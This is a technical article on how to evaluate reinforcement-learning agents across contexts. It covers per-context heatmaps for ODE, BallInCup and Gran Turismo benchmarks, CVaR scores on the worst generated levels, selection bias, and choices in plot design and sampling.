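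These figures assume that actions are real numbers. In the original task, an action is a complex number u + iv, with u and v both between −1 and 1, and the simulator keeps only the real part of the new position. Beukman and colleagues chose this because some contexts would otherwise be unsolvable. If the rate is simply a², for instance, no real action can lower x. With complex actions the effective rate is

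c₁·u + c₂·(u² − v²)

so setting v to 1 subtracts a further c₂. The fastest descents in the two contexts become −10.2 and −10.0, which makes them about equally easy. The action i (u = 0, v = 1) even lowers x for either sign of c₁, as long as c₂ is positive. Benad and colleagues explain their version as if actions were real, but they adapted it from this one. If they kept the complex actions, contexts differ less in difficulty than the table suggests.

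Reversing the sign of c₁ and of every action leaves the rate unchanged, so the contexts (c₁, c₂) and (−c₁, c₂) are equally hard. If an agent scores well in one and badly in the other, the difference comes from what it has learned.

### A drop without a place

The training and eval-in contexts have both coefficients between −5 and 5. In the eval-out contexts, each coefficient is either between −10 and −5 or between 5 and 10. The average returns, out of 200, were:

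| Agent | Training | Eval-in | Eval-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Concatenation | 180 | 181 | 126 |
| Decision Adapter | 183 | 183 | 172 |
| DMA*-SH | 183 | 182 | 173 |

Domain randomisation has no drop, but only because it does badly everywhere. The concatenation agent does as well on eval-in as in training but loses 55 points on eval-out. The Decision Adapter receives the same two coefficients and loses only 11 points, so the concatenation agent's problem is how it uses them.

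The score of 126 does not show where the agent fails.

### What the heatmap adds

The heatmap has a panel for each of six agents, with c₁ on the horizontal axis and c₂ on the vertical. The axes are labelled c₀ and c₁ in the figure, so "c₁" there means the second coefficient. Each axis has twelve intervals, 2.5 wide inside the training range and 1.25 wide outside it. Each cell's colour and printed number give its average return, and bold labels mark the contexts used in training.

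Different problems would produce different patterns. If an agent could not handle large positive or negative values of c₁, its scores would be low along the left and right edges. Low scores in a single corner would suggest trouble with a particular combination of coefficients. If the agent could handle only one sign of c₁, its scores would be low across the left or right half of the panel.

Benad and colleagues report that the concatenation agent struggles at extreme values of the first coefficient, both positive and negative. The printed numbers allow a more detailed reading. In eight rows of each panel, c₂ is outside the training range. The next table takes the leftmost and rightmost filled cells of each of those rows, where c₁ is most negative and most positive, and averages them over the four rows in each corner:

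| Corner | Concatenation | Decision Adapter | DMA*-SH |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ negative, c₂ negative | 167 | 186 | 173 |
| c₁ positive, c₂ negative | 112 | 182 | 178 |
| c₁ negative, c₂ positive | 149 | 160 | 179 |
| c₁ positive, c₂ positive | 129 | 191 | 177 |

The concatenation agent does poorly on both sides, but worse on the positive side. In all eight rows, it scores lower at the right end than at the left. The cells at the two ends are not exact mirror images, so they may differ in difficulty, but that is unlikely to explain the 55-point gap in the rows with negative c₂.

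The heatmap is even more useful for comparing the Decision Adapter and DMA*-SH, which have almost identical eval-out scores (172 and 173). DMA*-SH is about equally good in all four corners. The Decision Adapter is better in three of them and clearly worse in the fourth, where c₁ is negative and c₂ is positive. An engineer who knew the signs of the coefficients could use the heatmap to choose between the two agents, but the choice would look unimportant from the eval-out scores alone.

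The evidence for that weak corner is limited. The Decision Adapter scores lower there in all four rows, but the rows are not independent, because the same ten trained agents produced them all. The cells have no confidence intervals. If all ten runs used the same 20 training contexts, a new sample might move the weak corner. The corner averages are mostly higher than the eval-out scores, perhaps because some cells contain more contexts than others, so the averages are better for comparing corners than for judging an agent's overall performance.

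The concatenation agent's failures are also hard to attribute to c₁ alone, because c₂ is extreme as well in every eval-out context. The second coefficient seems to matter too, since in each corner of the map the agent's lowest eval-out score is in the row where c₂ is furthest from the training range.

Separating the two effects would require contexts with one coefficient inside the training range and the other outside. These contexts form four strips around the training square and make up half of the whole range, but the three context sets leave them out, as they do in BallInCup. The strips are not necessarily easier than the corners. For example, with real actions, the fastest descent at c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 10 is 0.025, far slower than in either of the two contexts worked out above.

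Beukman and colleagues did test the strips. They trained agents on 16 pairs of coefficients and tested them on a 21 by 21 grid of values from −10 to 10. In 220 of the 441 contexts, exactly one coefficient is outside the range from −5 to 5. The Decision Adapter did best and the concatenation agent came second, but they report this test as an average over the whole grid, so readers can't tell how much the strips contributed to the result.

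### Hard contexts and weak agents

Because all six panels use the same contexts, readers can also compare agents cell by cell. If one agent succeeds where another fails, the context is solvable and the failure comes from the second agent. If all six fail, the context may be too hard for any policy. This comparison takes less compute than training a specialist in every context, though six failures do not prove that a context is unsolvable.

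The heatmaps for two other tasks contain both cases. In Walker, where gravity and motor strength vary, all six agents do well in many unfamiliar contexts but fail almost completely when the motors are weak and gravity is strong. No agent averages more than 78 out of 1,000 in the six cells in that corner of the heatmap. The agents' overall eval-out scores, which are all between 546 and 585, don't show this difference. The robot may be too weak to walk in those six contexts, in which case the low scores there provide little evidence about generalisation.

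In BallInCup, the concatenation agent scores 821 on eval-out and DMA*-SH scores 719. Nearly all of that gap comes from the corner with long tendons and strong gravity. In three cells there, the concatenation agent averages between 652 and 689, while DMA*-SH averages between 114 and 164. The concatenation agent's scores show that these contexts can be solved, at least in many attempts, so the low scores are a failure of DMA*-SH. In a fourth cell, with the longest tendons and the strongest gravity, no agent averages more than 4. Everywhere else outside the training range, the two agents differ by no more than 70 points.

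DMA*-SH has the best overall eval-out score on the benchmark, but a user could not tell from that score or from its BallInCup average that it fails in this corner of the heatmap.

### Up to six coefficients

Benad and colleagues also extend the ODE task to k coefficients, with k from 1 to 6. The rate becomes

c₁·a + c₂·a² + … + cₖ·aᵏ

and every coefficient has the same training and eval-out ranges as before. A heatmap with twelve intervals per axis would need almost three million cells for six coefficients. For this experiment they return to the IQM, with one score per agent and context set, pooled over all six versions of the task.

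They report that DMA*-SH copes well with the extra coefficients, while the concatenation agent struggles on both eval-in and eval-out. With two coefficients, the concatenation agent lost nothing on eval-in. A likely reason for the change is that 20 training contexts cover a smaller share of the possible combinations as coefficients are added. Two coefficients have four combinations of signs, but six have 64, so at least 44 of those never occur in training. Many eval-in contexts therefore test combinatorial interpolation.

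The pooled score supports the claim that DMA*-SH is better across the six versions together. It is weaker evidence about how each agent responds to additional coefficients, because it does not show whether the concatenation agent declines steadily or collapses at a particular k. If the IQM pools one score per version and run, the 15 lowest scores, which it drops, could include all ten runs of the six-coefficient version. Plotting a separate score for each k would take only six points per agent and would show the trend.

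The context sets also cover less of the range as k grows. With six coefficients, 97% of the possibilities are contexts with some values inside the training range and some outside it, and neither eval-in nor eval-out contains any of them.

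## Cars and generated levels: contexts without natural axes

Curves and heatmaps work when a researcher can place each context on a scale, but some contexts don't fit on one. A car differs from other cars in dozens of ways, and a randomly generated maze may have no description except the seed that produced it. Researchers can still record a score for every car or maze, but they need another way to arrange the scores.

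### A hundred unusual cars

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) train agents to race in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic driving game with about 500 cars. Their method, SPARC, is for agents that can receive the context in training but not afterwards. It trains two policies at the same time. The expert policy receives the car's features, such as its mass, width and drive train, and an encoder network turns them into a code. The adapter policy receives its last 50 observations and actions instead, and a second network learns to produce the same code from them by minimising

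(ψ(c) − φ(h))²

where c is the car's features, ψ the encoder, h the recent history and φ the second network. The adapter copies the rest of its network from the expert, and only the adapter drives in the tests. An older method, RMA, trains the expert first, freezes it and then trains the adapter, so researchers have to choose which version of the expert to freeze.

No single feature separates ordinary cars from unusual ones, so the researchers ranked the cars with an isolation forest. This algorithm splits the data at random values of random features and counts the splits needed to separate each car from the rest, which is a small number for unusual cars. The agents trained on the most ordinary 80% of cars and faced the other 20% only in testing. Three of the test cars, named in the appendix of the 2025 preprint, are a tiny, over-responsive racing kart, the extremely fast Dodge Tomahawk and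 a heavy Toyota pickup truck. All three are eval-out contexts, but the kart and the pickup are unusual in nearly opposite ways. There is no eval-in set, because the agents trained on all the ordinary cars.

For each track, Grooten and colleagues report the percentage of cars in which the agent completes a lap, and a lap-time ratio. The ratio is the agent's lap time divided by that of the game's built-in driver in the same car, averaged over cars, and an unfinished lap counts as 2. If a share f of the laps is unfinished and the reported ratio is R, the average over finished laps alone is (R − 2f) / (1 − f). The last column of this table applies that formula to the test cars on the two longer tracks:

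| Track | Agent | Cars finished | Reported ratio | Ratio on finished laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | Observation only | 95.2% | 1.064 | 1.016 |
| Grand Valley | Observation and history | 92.6% | 1.083 | 1.009 |
| Grand Valley | RMA | 97.1% | 1.056 | 1.028 |
| Grand Valley | SPARC | 98.1% | 1.049 | 1.030 |
| Grand Valley | Told the car's features | 90.9% | 1.135 | 1.049 |
| Nürburgring | Observation only | 81.9% | 1.175 | 0.992 |
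| Nürburgring | Observation and history | 86.7% | 1.120 | 0.986 |
| Nürburgring | RMA | 78.0% | 1.300 | 1.102 |
| Nürburgring | SPARC | 89.0% | 1.120 | 1.011 |
| Nürburgring | Told the car's features | 89.6% | 1.118 | 1.016 |

Among the agents that don't receive the car's features in testing, SPARC has the best reported ratio on both tracks, though only by 0.0005 on the Nürburgring. On finished laps, however, the plain history agent is faster on both tracks, so SPARC's lead comes from finishing with more cars. The last column is a little unfair to SPARC, since the extra cars it finishes with are probably hard to drive quickly. But the reported ratio depends on the penalty for an unfinished lap, and if that penalty were 1.9 instead of 2, the history agent would lead on the Nürburgring.

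On the third track, a short course with dirt sections, SPARC finished with every test car but was slightly slower than the observation-only agent, with a ratio of 0.963 against 0.956. The agent that was told the car's features had the best ratio on the training cars on all three tracks, but it finished with only 85% of the test cars on the short course. The unfinished laps raised its reported ratio there to 1.135, though the ratio alone does not distinguish them from slow driving. Given the completion rate, its ratio on finished laps works out at 0.987.

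The paper gives no results for individual cars. The percentages imply that SPARC was tested with 103 cars on Grand Valley and that its three runs failed to finish with one, two and three of them. Those six failures could involve only three cars, which SPARC can't handle reliably, or six different cars, which would suggest that the weaknesses vary from run to run. A one-line list of the unfinished cars would show which is true.

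*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) shows how useful such a list can be. It reports the solve rate for each hand-designed test problem by name, with a 95% interval. One method solves "walls-maze_4r-red_key" in 62% of attempts, but the versions ending in "red_ball" and "red_square" in only 2% each. All three names share the same maze part, so the layout alone probably doesn't make the other two hard. Car names could offer similar clues, because readers know roughly what a kart is. The isolation forest's score could also serve as an axis, although it might put the kart next to the pickup.

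Grooten and colleagues publish detailed results for an experiment that has axes. They varied the engine power and mass of one fairly standard racing car from 50% to 150% of their defaults in steps of 5%, which gives 441 settings. The agents trained on settings between 75% and 125%. In the 320 settings outside that range, RMA finished 99.2% of laps and SPARC 99.9%. If each of the three runs drove one lap per setting, that is about eight unfinished laps for RMA and one for SPARC. The averages are close, but the heatmaps show that RMA struggles with light cars that have powerful engines, so someone who wants to tune a car that way has a reason to choose SPARC. RMA and SPARC also differ by about one percentage point on Grand Valley, but nobody can tell which kinds of car account for that difference.

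Even a list of cars would not have covered the last change that the agents faced. In March 2025 an update altered the game's physics, and the researchers did not know exactly how. They tested the agents again on Grand Valley without retraining them:

| Agent | Test cars finished, before | Test cars finished, after | Training cars finished, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 93.2% | 74.8% | 89.1% |
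| RMA | 95.2% | 81.6% | 95.2% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| Told the car's features | 93.2% | 91.3% | 99.8% |

After the update, the agent that was told the features did best with the training cars, and SPARC did best with the test cars. The percentages are out of 412 training cars and 103 test cars. Across all 515 cars, the two agents tie, each finishing with 505.

### Levels that come from a seed

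Cars can at least be described by their features, but in many benchmarks with procedurally generated levels, the researcher controls only a random seed, and the program uses it to decide everything else about the level. In ProcGen's standard test, for example, an agent trains on 200 seeds and is tested on the full range. Of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 21 have generated levels.

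Seeds have no meaningful order, so a plot of return against seed would have no meaningful shape, and no seed is slightly outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the only meaningful choice in such a benchmark is how many levels to train on. To find out what made a level hard, someone has to label the generated levels or go into the generator's code to expose its settings. Controlling those settings often takes even more work.

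If researchers can control the settings, they can change one thing at a time. They can also check that a test combination is new, which is difficult when a seed determines everything. Kirk and colleagues still consider generated levels necessary for variety, so they recommend combining the two approaches, as the game Obstacle Tower does. It generates its floor layouts from a seed but lets researchers control its visual features.

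### Scores on the worst levels

Levels without axes can still be sorted by score. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at α% is the mean score over the worst α% of levels. With N levels and scores in ascending order, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_N, it is

CVaR = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k) / k, where k = αN / 100

Policy A in the earlier example scores 0 in five of 20 contexts and 1 in the rest, so its CVaR at 25% is 0, while its IQM is 1. The two measures use entirely separate scores, so they respond to different numbers of failures:

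| Contexts that score 0, out of 20 | CVaR at 25% | IQM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.25 |

The first five failures lower only the CVaR, and the next ten lower only the IQM. Reporting both therefore covers everything except the top quarter.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) introduced a test of this kind in *No Regrets*, which studies how to choose training levels from a generator. Earlier papers mostly tested their agents on a few hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues object that such levels are arbitrary, and that they don't test whether an agent copes with the worst solvable levels, which is what these training methods promise. Their procedure has four steps:

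1. Generate 10,000 random levels in which the goal is reachable.
2. Run the trained policy for ten episodes on each level.
3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the policy again on those levels and report its average success in the new episodes.

They repeat this for every training run and plot the mean against α. The restriction to solvable levels matters because if a quarter of the levels were impossible, every policy would have a CVaR of 0 at 25%.

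The paper's own training method, SFL (Sampling for Learnability), picks levels that the agent solves some of the time. It scores each level's learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so the maximum is 0.25, at p = 0.5. Two established methods, PLR and ACCEL, aim for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, but they have to estimate that shortfall, and Rutherford and colleagues found that the estimates were poor. On average, agents already succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts on the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored, and the learnability of those levels was only 0.01 or 0.02. The levels SFL selected had an average success rate of 59% and a learnability of 0.22.

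In JaxNav, where a simulated robot uses laser distance readings to steer around obstacles, all the methods had similar average success over the 10,000 levels, but SFL was better on the worst levels over a wide range of α. In Minigrid, a set of grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed levels, and SFL was again significantly better on the worst generated ones. The usual scores alone would have given little reason to prefer SFL. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) has since used the same procedure on Minigrid.

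A CVaR doesn't show what the worst levels have in common. To look for clues, Rutherford and colleagues repeated the test on levels with at most half the usual maximum number of obstacles. SFL kept its lead in JaxNav, but in Minigrid the methods performed very similarly, so its advantage there seems to depend on mazes with many walls. In JaxNav, the levels that SFL and PLR chose for training differed little in number of walls or shortest path length. Levels with high learnability tended to require a lot of turning and careful steering, which neither measurement captures, so labelling levels after the fact works only if someone identifies the relevant features.

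### Why the worst levels need fresh episodes

The second round of episodes corrects a selection bias. A level can rank among the worst because it is hard or because the policy was unlucky there, and averaging the episodes used to select it counts the bad luck as difficulty.

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) demonstrate the size of the problem in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, a benchmark in which simulated four-legged robots walk over generated terrain. They simulated 2,000 levels with a true success rate of 0.5 each and four episodes per level. No level is harder than another, so the true CVaR is 0.5 at any α. But by chance about 6% of levels have no successes and another 25% have exactly one. The worst quarter therefore consists of 6.25% of levels that score 0 and 18.75% that score 0.25, with an average of

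(6.25 × 0 + 18.75 × 0.25) / 25 ≈ 0.19

Running ten episodes per level, as Rutherford and colleagues do, would raise this only to about 0.30. The bias is also larger for smaller α. With ten episodes, the worst 1% of these levels would average 0.09, so a plot against α would rise steeply even though every level is equally hard.

The bad luck that got a level selected does not carry over to fresh episodes, so they average 0.5. Gilewicz and colleagues use a variant called cross-fitting. They run two sets of four episodes on each level, select the worst levels from one set and score them on the other, then swap the sets and average the two results. In the simulation this gives 0.49.

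Even with fresh episodes, the selected levels may not be the worst ones. Suppose a quarter of the levels have a true success rate of 0.4 and the others 0.6, again with four episodes each. The true CVaR at 25% is 0.4. More than half of the selected levels will be easier ones where the policy was unlucky, so fresh episodes average about 0.51, which is too high, while reusing the original episodes gives 0.20, which is too low. Only more episodes per level bring the estimate closer to 0.4.

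The robot results show signs of this. A true CVaR can't be higher than the mean, but for the robot W01-TEK on mild terrain, one training method has a mean success of 89.9% and a cross-fitted CVaR of 90.3%. Either the levels hardly differ in difficulty or eight episodes are too few to find the hard ones. On terrain at full difficulty, the ranking does pick out harder levels. An adaptation of SFL solves 40.3% of those levels overall but 18.3% in its worst quarter, and a variant of ACCEL solves 40.5% overall but 23.6% in its worst quarter.

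### Two policies on the same levels

Each policy has its own worst levels, so two policies with the same CVaR may fail on different levels. Rutherford and colleagues compare policies with a heatmap whose axes are scores instead of contexts. One axis is the percentage of attempts in which method A solves a level, the other is the same percentage for method B, and each cell shows the number of levels with that pair of scores.

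Suppose two policies each solve 9,000 of 10,000 levels every time and never solve the other 1,000. Their means, IQMs and CVaRs are identical. The heatmap distinguishes two cases:

| | Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same failures | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Different failures | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

If the failures are different, a researcher can open the levels in the "only A" cell and look for a pattern.

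In JaxNav, the brightest part of the heatmaps is the corner where both methods solve the level, which explains why the averages are so close. Away from that corner, more levels lie on SFL's side of the diagonal than on the side of domain randomisation, PLR or ACCEL, though some levels favour the other method. The heatmaps average over training runs, so a 50% score could mean that every run solves the level half the time, or that half the runs always solve it and the rest never do.

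Some of the spread around the diagonal is noise. Gilewicz and colleagues, who make the same kind of comparison, calculate how far apart two identical policies would appear because of chance in individual episodes. With their 40 episodes per level and method, two identical policies with a true success rate of 50% on a level would differ by about nine percentage points on average. This figure doesn't include differences between training runs, so a slightly larger gap is still weak evidence of a real difference.

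Their generator also follows Kirk and colleagues' advice. A seed determines only the fine detail of the terrain, while eight numbers set properties such as the slope, the height of the stairs and the width of the gaps. This lets the researchers increase one feature on otherwise flat ground and record the largest value at which the robot succeeds half the time, with lengths scaled to the robot's size. A robot called Go1 climbed stairs of up to 4.1 cm with the best training method and 3.6 cm with the adaptation of SFL. No method got Go1 across gaps wider than 2.7 cm, and none got two other robots, Go2 and Spot, across even the narrowest gap tested, 1 cm. An engineer can use these limits directly, although they don't cover terrain that combines stairs with gaps.

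## Designing and reading a per-context plot

A plot with a score for every context can mislead as easily as an average. Chance affects a single cell in the plot more than an overall score, and a researcher's choice of colours, bins and test contexts can create or hide a pattern.

### Four published designs

The next table compares two plots that Benjamins and colleagues made with the CARL library, Prasanna and colleagues' bar plots for their Dreamer agents, and Benad and colleagues' heatmaps for the Actuator Inversion Benchmark.

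| Plot | Variables | Marking of trained contexts | Scores | Runs × rollouts per context | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARL pendulum, cumulative curves | One at a time | Curve labelled 1.0, the default | Every return | 10 × 10 | Full distribution of returns |
| CARL CartPole, maps | Two | Outline around the training region | Mean return | 10 × 5 | None |
| Dreamer, bar plots | One | Shaded training range | Mean return, beside specialist and random returns | 10 × 50 | Standard error |
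| Actuator Inversion Benchmark, heatmaps | Two | Bold labels | Mean return | 10 × 10 | None |

All four plots show unnormalised scores. A plot of a single task doesn't need a common scale, so it can avoid the distortions of dividing by a reference agent's return. Prasanna and colleagues instead show the specialist's return next to the agents' returns, so readers can judge whether a low bar reflects a hard context.

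An outline or a shaded band shows the training range, but not how densely the training contexts cover it. In Benad and colleagues' ODE task, the heatmap divides the training square into 16 cells, and the agents train on 20 contexts. If those contexts are chosen at random, about four cells contain none. Bold labels show these gaps. With 1,000 training contexts, as in the CARL maps, an outline is enough.

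The caption needs to define the error bars. With ten runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.26 standard errors on each side of the mean. The error bars in the Dreamer plots are therefore less than half as long as 95% intervals for the same data, so two bars that look clearly separated might overlap if they were drawn as 95% intervals.

### Curve, bars, heatmap or difference map

A curve suits a single continuous variable tested at closely spaced values. The line between two tested points implies that results in between would fall on it. This may be wrong near a threshold, such as the pendulum's speed limit, so the tested points should stay visible.

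Bars work well when there are few contexts or when the contexts have no numerical order, such as named cars. Bars also need a meaningful zero. Pendulum returns are negative and zero is the best possible, so the longest bar would belong to the worst agent, a problem that dots avoid.

A heatmap suits two continuous variables, but people compare heights on a shared axis more accurately than shades of colour. If one variable has only a few values, a curve for each value is often clearer. In Benad and colleagues' CartPole task, for example, the motor is either normal or reversed, so two curves over pole length would show all the results. They publish both a bar plot and a heatmap for this task.

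To compare two methods, a researcher can subtract one method's score from the other's in every cell and plot the differences. This would work well for BallInCup, where nearly all of the concatenation agent's lead over DMA*-SH comes from one corner of the map. However, both agents fail in the cell with the longest tendons and strongest gravity, so the difference there would be almost zero, as it would be in a cell where both succeed. A difference map therefore needs the original maps beside it. Differences are also noisier than the scores. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 7 points, their difference has a standard error of about 10.

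### Colours, bins and axes

The choice of colour scale changes how large the differences in the ODE heatmaps look. The Decision Adapter averages 160 out of 200 in its weak corner and 182 to 191 in the others, while DMA*-SH averages between 173 and 179 in all four. The gap between the Decision Adapter's best and worst corners is easy to miss on a colour scale from 0 to 200, where it covers less than a sixth of the range, but looks like a collapse on a scale from 150 to 200, where it covers more than half.

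Colour bands can create or hide a boundary. Suppose a plot uses two colours and switches between them at a score of 180. The Decision Adapter's weak corner then has the same colour as all four of DMA*-SH's corners, so a score of 160 looks like a score of 179. If the switch is at 170 instead, only the weak corner has the lower colour. Rainbow colour scales have a similar problem because the hue changes faster at some values than at others. A scale whose brightness changes evenly avoids this, and all panels should share the same range. Printing the score in each cell, as Benad and colleagues do, also lets readers check the colours against the numbers.

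Binning can make an abrupt change in success rate look gradual. Suppose an agent always fails on a pendulum whose speed limit is 0.6 times the default or lower, and always succeeds at 0.7 or higher. A bin that combines the values from 0.5 to 0.9 will show 60% success, between a bin at 0% and a bin at 100%. Wide bins can also make a gradual change look abrupt. If success falls steadily from 100% to 0% along an axis, a plot with two bins shows 75% and 25%. Aligning the bins with the edge of the training range, as the ODE heatmaps do, prevents any cell from mixing interpolation with extrapolation.

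The spacing of the axis matters too. Prasanna and colleagues tested 14 pole lengths, spaced 0.05 apart outside the training range and 0.1 apart inside it. Ten of the lengths are outside the range but cover only a little over half of the tested span. If the plot gave each length one evenly spaced bar, extrapolation would take up more than two thirds of it.

If contexts have no natural order and a researcher sorts them by score, the scores used for sorting should come from separate rollouts from those plotted, as in the tests on the worst levels. Sorting by one method's scores also makes that method's bars look smooth and the other method's bars look erratic.

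### Thirty-three false alarms

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts in every context, and a researcher tests it with five rollouts in each cell of a 20 by 20 map. The chance that a cell shows three or fewer successes is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 · 0.9⁴ · 0.1 ≈ 0.08

About 33 of the 400 cells will therefore have a measured success rate of 60% or less, even though the agent is equally good in all of them. The expected number falls to five with ten rollouts per cell and to 0.2 with 20.

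A confidence interval for each cell prevents most of these mistakes. The exact 95% interval for three successes in five attempts runs from 15% to 95%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of 90%. With two or fewer successes, the interval excludes 90%. If the true rate were 90% in all 400 cells, only about three would have so few successes by chance.

Retesting takes far fewer episodes than adding rollouts everywhere. Going from five rollouts to 20 in every cell takes 6,000 more episodes, while running 20 fresh rollouts in each of the 33 suspicious cells takes 660. Retesting will almost certainly clear all 33, as long as the researcher judges each cell by its fresh rollouts alone. But it misses weak cells that looked good the first time. A cell with a true success rate of 50% has a 19% chance of at least four successes in five attempts.

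Another option is to pool each cell with its neighbours. A block of three by three cells has 45 rollouts instead of five, which reduces the standard error from 13 percentage points to 4.5. Pooling also blurs the map. If the agent always fails in one cell and succeeds 90% of the time in the eight around it, the pooled score for that cell is 80%.

Even without pooling, a cluster of low cells is better evidence of a real weakness than the same number scattered across the map. If the errors in different cells are independent, the chance that false alarms fill a two-by-two block anywhere on the map is less than 2%. But the cells share the same trained agents, so one agent that learned badly can lower a whole region.

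### More rollouts or more runs

Two sources of chance affect the mean score in a cell. Training runs produce better and worse agents, and each agent has better and worse episodes. With R runs and E rollouts per run, the variance of the mean is

V(runs) / R + V(rollouts) / (R · E)

where V(runs) is the variance of the agents' true scores in that context, and V(rollouts) is the variance of one agent's returns from episode to episode. Extra rollouts reduce only the second term. For an invented context where the standard deviation is 20 points between runs and 30 points between rollouts, the standard errors are:

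| Runs | Rollouts per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.5 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 6.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 5.4 |

The first three rows use the run and rollout counts from the CARL maps, the Actuator Inversion Benchmark and the Dreamer study. In this example, the Dreamer study's 50 rollouts would be little better than the CARL maps' five, because both use only ten agents. Doubling the number of runs helps more than adding any number of rollouts.

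Whether to add runs or rollouts depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know where a training method tends to fail needs more runs. An engineer deploying one trained agent should test that agent with more rollouts, since other agents trained with the same method may fail in different contexts.

### Failed runs inside a cell

One or two runs that fail completely can lower the average to a middling score in every cell. This may have happened in DI-Friction, a task in Benad and colleagues' benchmark. The agent pushes a point mass across a plane to a goal, and the mass and friction vary. On the training contexts, the concatenation agent scores 71, with a 95% interval from 55 to 79, which extends 16 points below the score but only 8 above it.

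Nine runs at 79 and one at 0 would explain these numbers. Their mean is 71.1, and a bootstrap interval would run from about 55, where the failed run is drawn three times in ten, to 79, where it isn't drawn at all. Other combinations fit less well. For example, two runs at 40 and eight at 79 have nearly the same mean, but their interval would start at about 60. Domain randomisation's result on the same task, 72 with an interval from 56 to 81, also fits a single failed run. Three other methods score between 80 and 82 with intervals only one point wide, so the task itself isn't the obstacle. Only the scores of the individual runs could confirm this explanation.

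If it is correct, the failed run lowers every cell of the concatenation agent's heatmap by about a tenth. The agent would look slightly weak everywhere, even though nine of its ten runs succeeded. A researcher can make such a failure visible by printing the number of successful runs in each cell, such as "9/10", or by drawing a small map for each run.

Leaving out the failed runs does not solve the problem, because the plot then shows how quickly training succeeds but not how often. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plot training progress on several versions of three control tasks. According to a footnote, if some runs succeed on a version and others fail, the plot includes only the successful ones.

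### Six variables and 64 million cells

With 20 values per axis, a map of two variables has 400 cells, while a full grid over six variables has 64 million. At five rollouts per cell, the six-variable grid would take 320 million episodes for each trained agent.

The usual compromise is to draw slices, which are maps that vary two variables and keep the others at their default values. The CARL maps are slices. Six variables make 15 pairs, so a complete set of slices has 6,000 cells. But slices can miss a failure that needs three unusual values at once. Suppose a robot falls only when its load, the slipperiness of the floor and the weakness of its motors are all in the top quarter of their ranges. If the defaults are in the middle of those ranges, none of the 15 maps shows a fall, because every slice keeps at least one of the three variables at its default.

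Averaging over the other variables instead of fixing them would reveal part of the problem. On a map of load and slipperiness, the corner where both are high would have a success rate of 75%, because in a quarter of those contexts the motors are weak enough to cause a fall. But the map would not show that the failures depend on motor strength.

Random sampling works better in this example. The robot falls in one context out of 64, so 1,000 random contexts would include about 16 failures, all with high values of the same three variables. A researcher could find the cause by listing the failures, using a sixth as many contexts as the slices need. Random sampling is less effective for rarer failures. If four variables had to be in their top quarter, only about four of the 1,000 contexts would fail, and the common cause would be harder to recognise.

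### Cells that no policy could solve

Comparisons with specialists can help identify unsolvable contexts after testing, but some researchers check for them beforehand. Jayawardana and colleagues verified that every version of their three control tasks was solvable with the available motor power. For their Super Mario experiment, Benjamins and colleagues automatically analysed the generated levels and kept only the playable ones.

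For several other tasks, Benjamins and colleagues limited the training range to values at which an agent could still do better than fail. This is a weaker check because it depends on what an agent achieved. It can exclude contexts that are solvable but difficult, where a per-context plot is most useful.

The plot should visually distinguish cells where the agent fails, cells that no policy can solve and cells that were not tested. The CARL maps use black dots for untested places. Hatching could mark impossible cells if a physical argument or a thorough search supports the label.

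### Which contexts to test

Jayawardana and colleagues show how strongly conclusions can depend on the choice of test contexts. They study training methods rather than single policies, and train a separate agent for each version of a task. Their main example is traffic light control, where the score is the average delay per vehicle divided by the delay under a controller that changes the lights on a fixed schedule. A score of 1 matches that controller, and lower is better.

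At a single intersection in Ingolstadt, the reinforcement learning method IPPO scored 0.84. Over 164 intersections from Salt Lake City, weighted by how common each type is, it scored about 1.7, the worst of the six methods tested. The two methods without learning, a fixed schedule with some tuning and max pressure, did better than all four reinforcement learning methods. This shows that one intersection was a poor basis for ranking the methods, though Jayawardana and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that reinforcement learning is unsuitable for traffic lights. They found a similar effect on CartPole, where four algorithms all scored perfectly on the standard version but not over 576 versions.

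The weighting also matters for heatmaps, which give every cell the same area however rare its context is. An agent that fails in 5% of the cells looks reliable on the map, even if half of the robots in use operate in those contexts. Drawing a dot for each context, sized by how common the context is, would correct this.

Testing every context may take too much compute. Jayawardana and colleagues grouped similar intersections, tested one from each group and gave its result the weight of the whole group. This was generally more accurate than random sampling, but they had to test about half of the 164 intersections to estimate the overall score reasonably accurately. Even when the overall estimate is accurate, this method can miss a local failure, since the tested intersection may not share the problems of the others in its group.

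### Contexts that change during an episode

The plots so far assume that the context stays fixed while the agent acts. Biedenkapp, in *Contextual Intelligence* (2026), argues that this is often unrealistic and distinguishes two kinds of context. The environment imposes allogenic contexts, such as gravity or the type of ground. These mostly stay constant but can change abruptly, for example when a delivery robot drives off the pavement onto grass to let a pedestrian pass. Autogenic contexts, such as battery charge or wear, result from the agent's own behaviour and tend to change gradually.

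An abrupt change in friction involves two values, so a heatmap could put the friction before the change on one axis and the friction after it on the other. The diagonal would contain the episodes in which friction stays the same, the only ones an ordinary per-context test covers. An agent that is slow to notice the change could succeed everywhere on the diagonal and still fail when it moves from pavement to grass. The time of the change would add a third variable.

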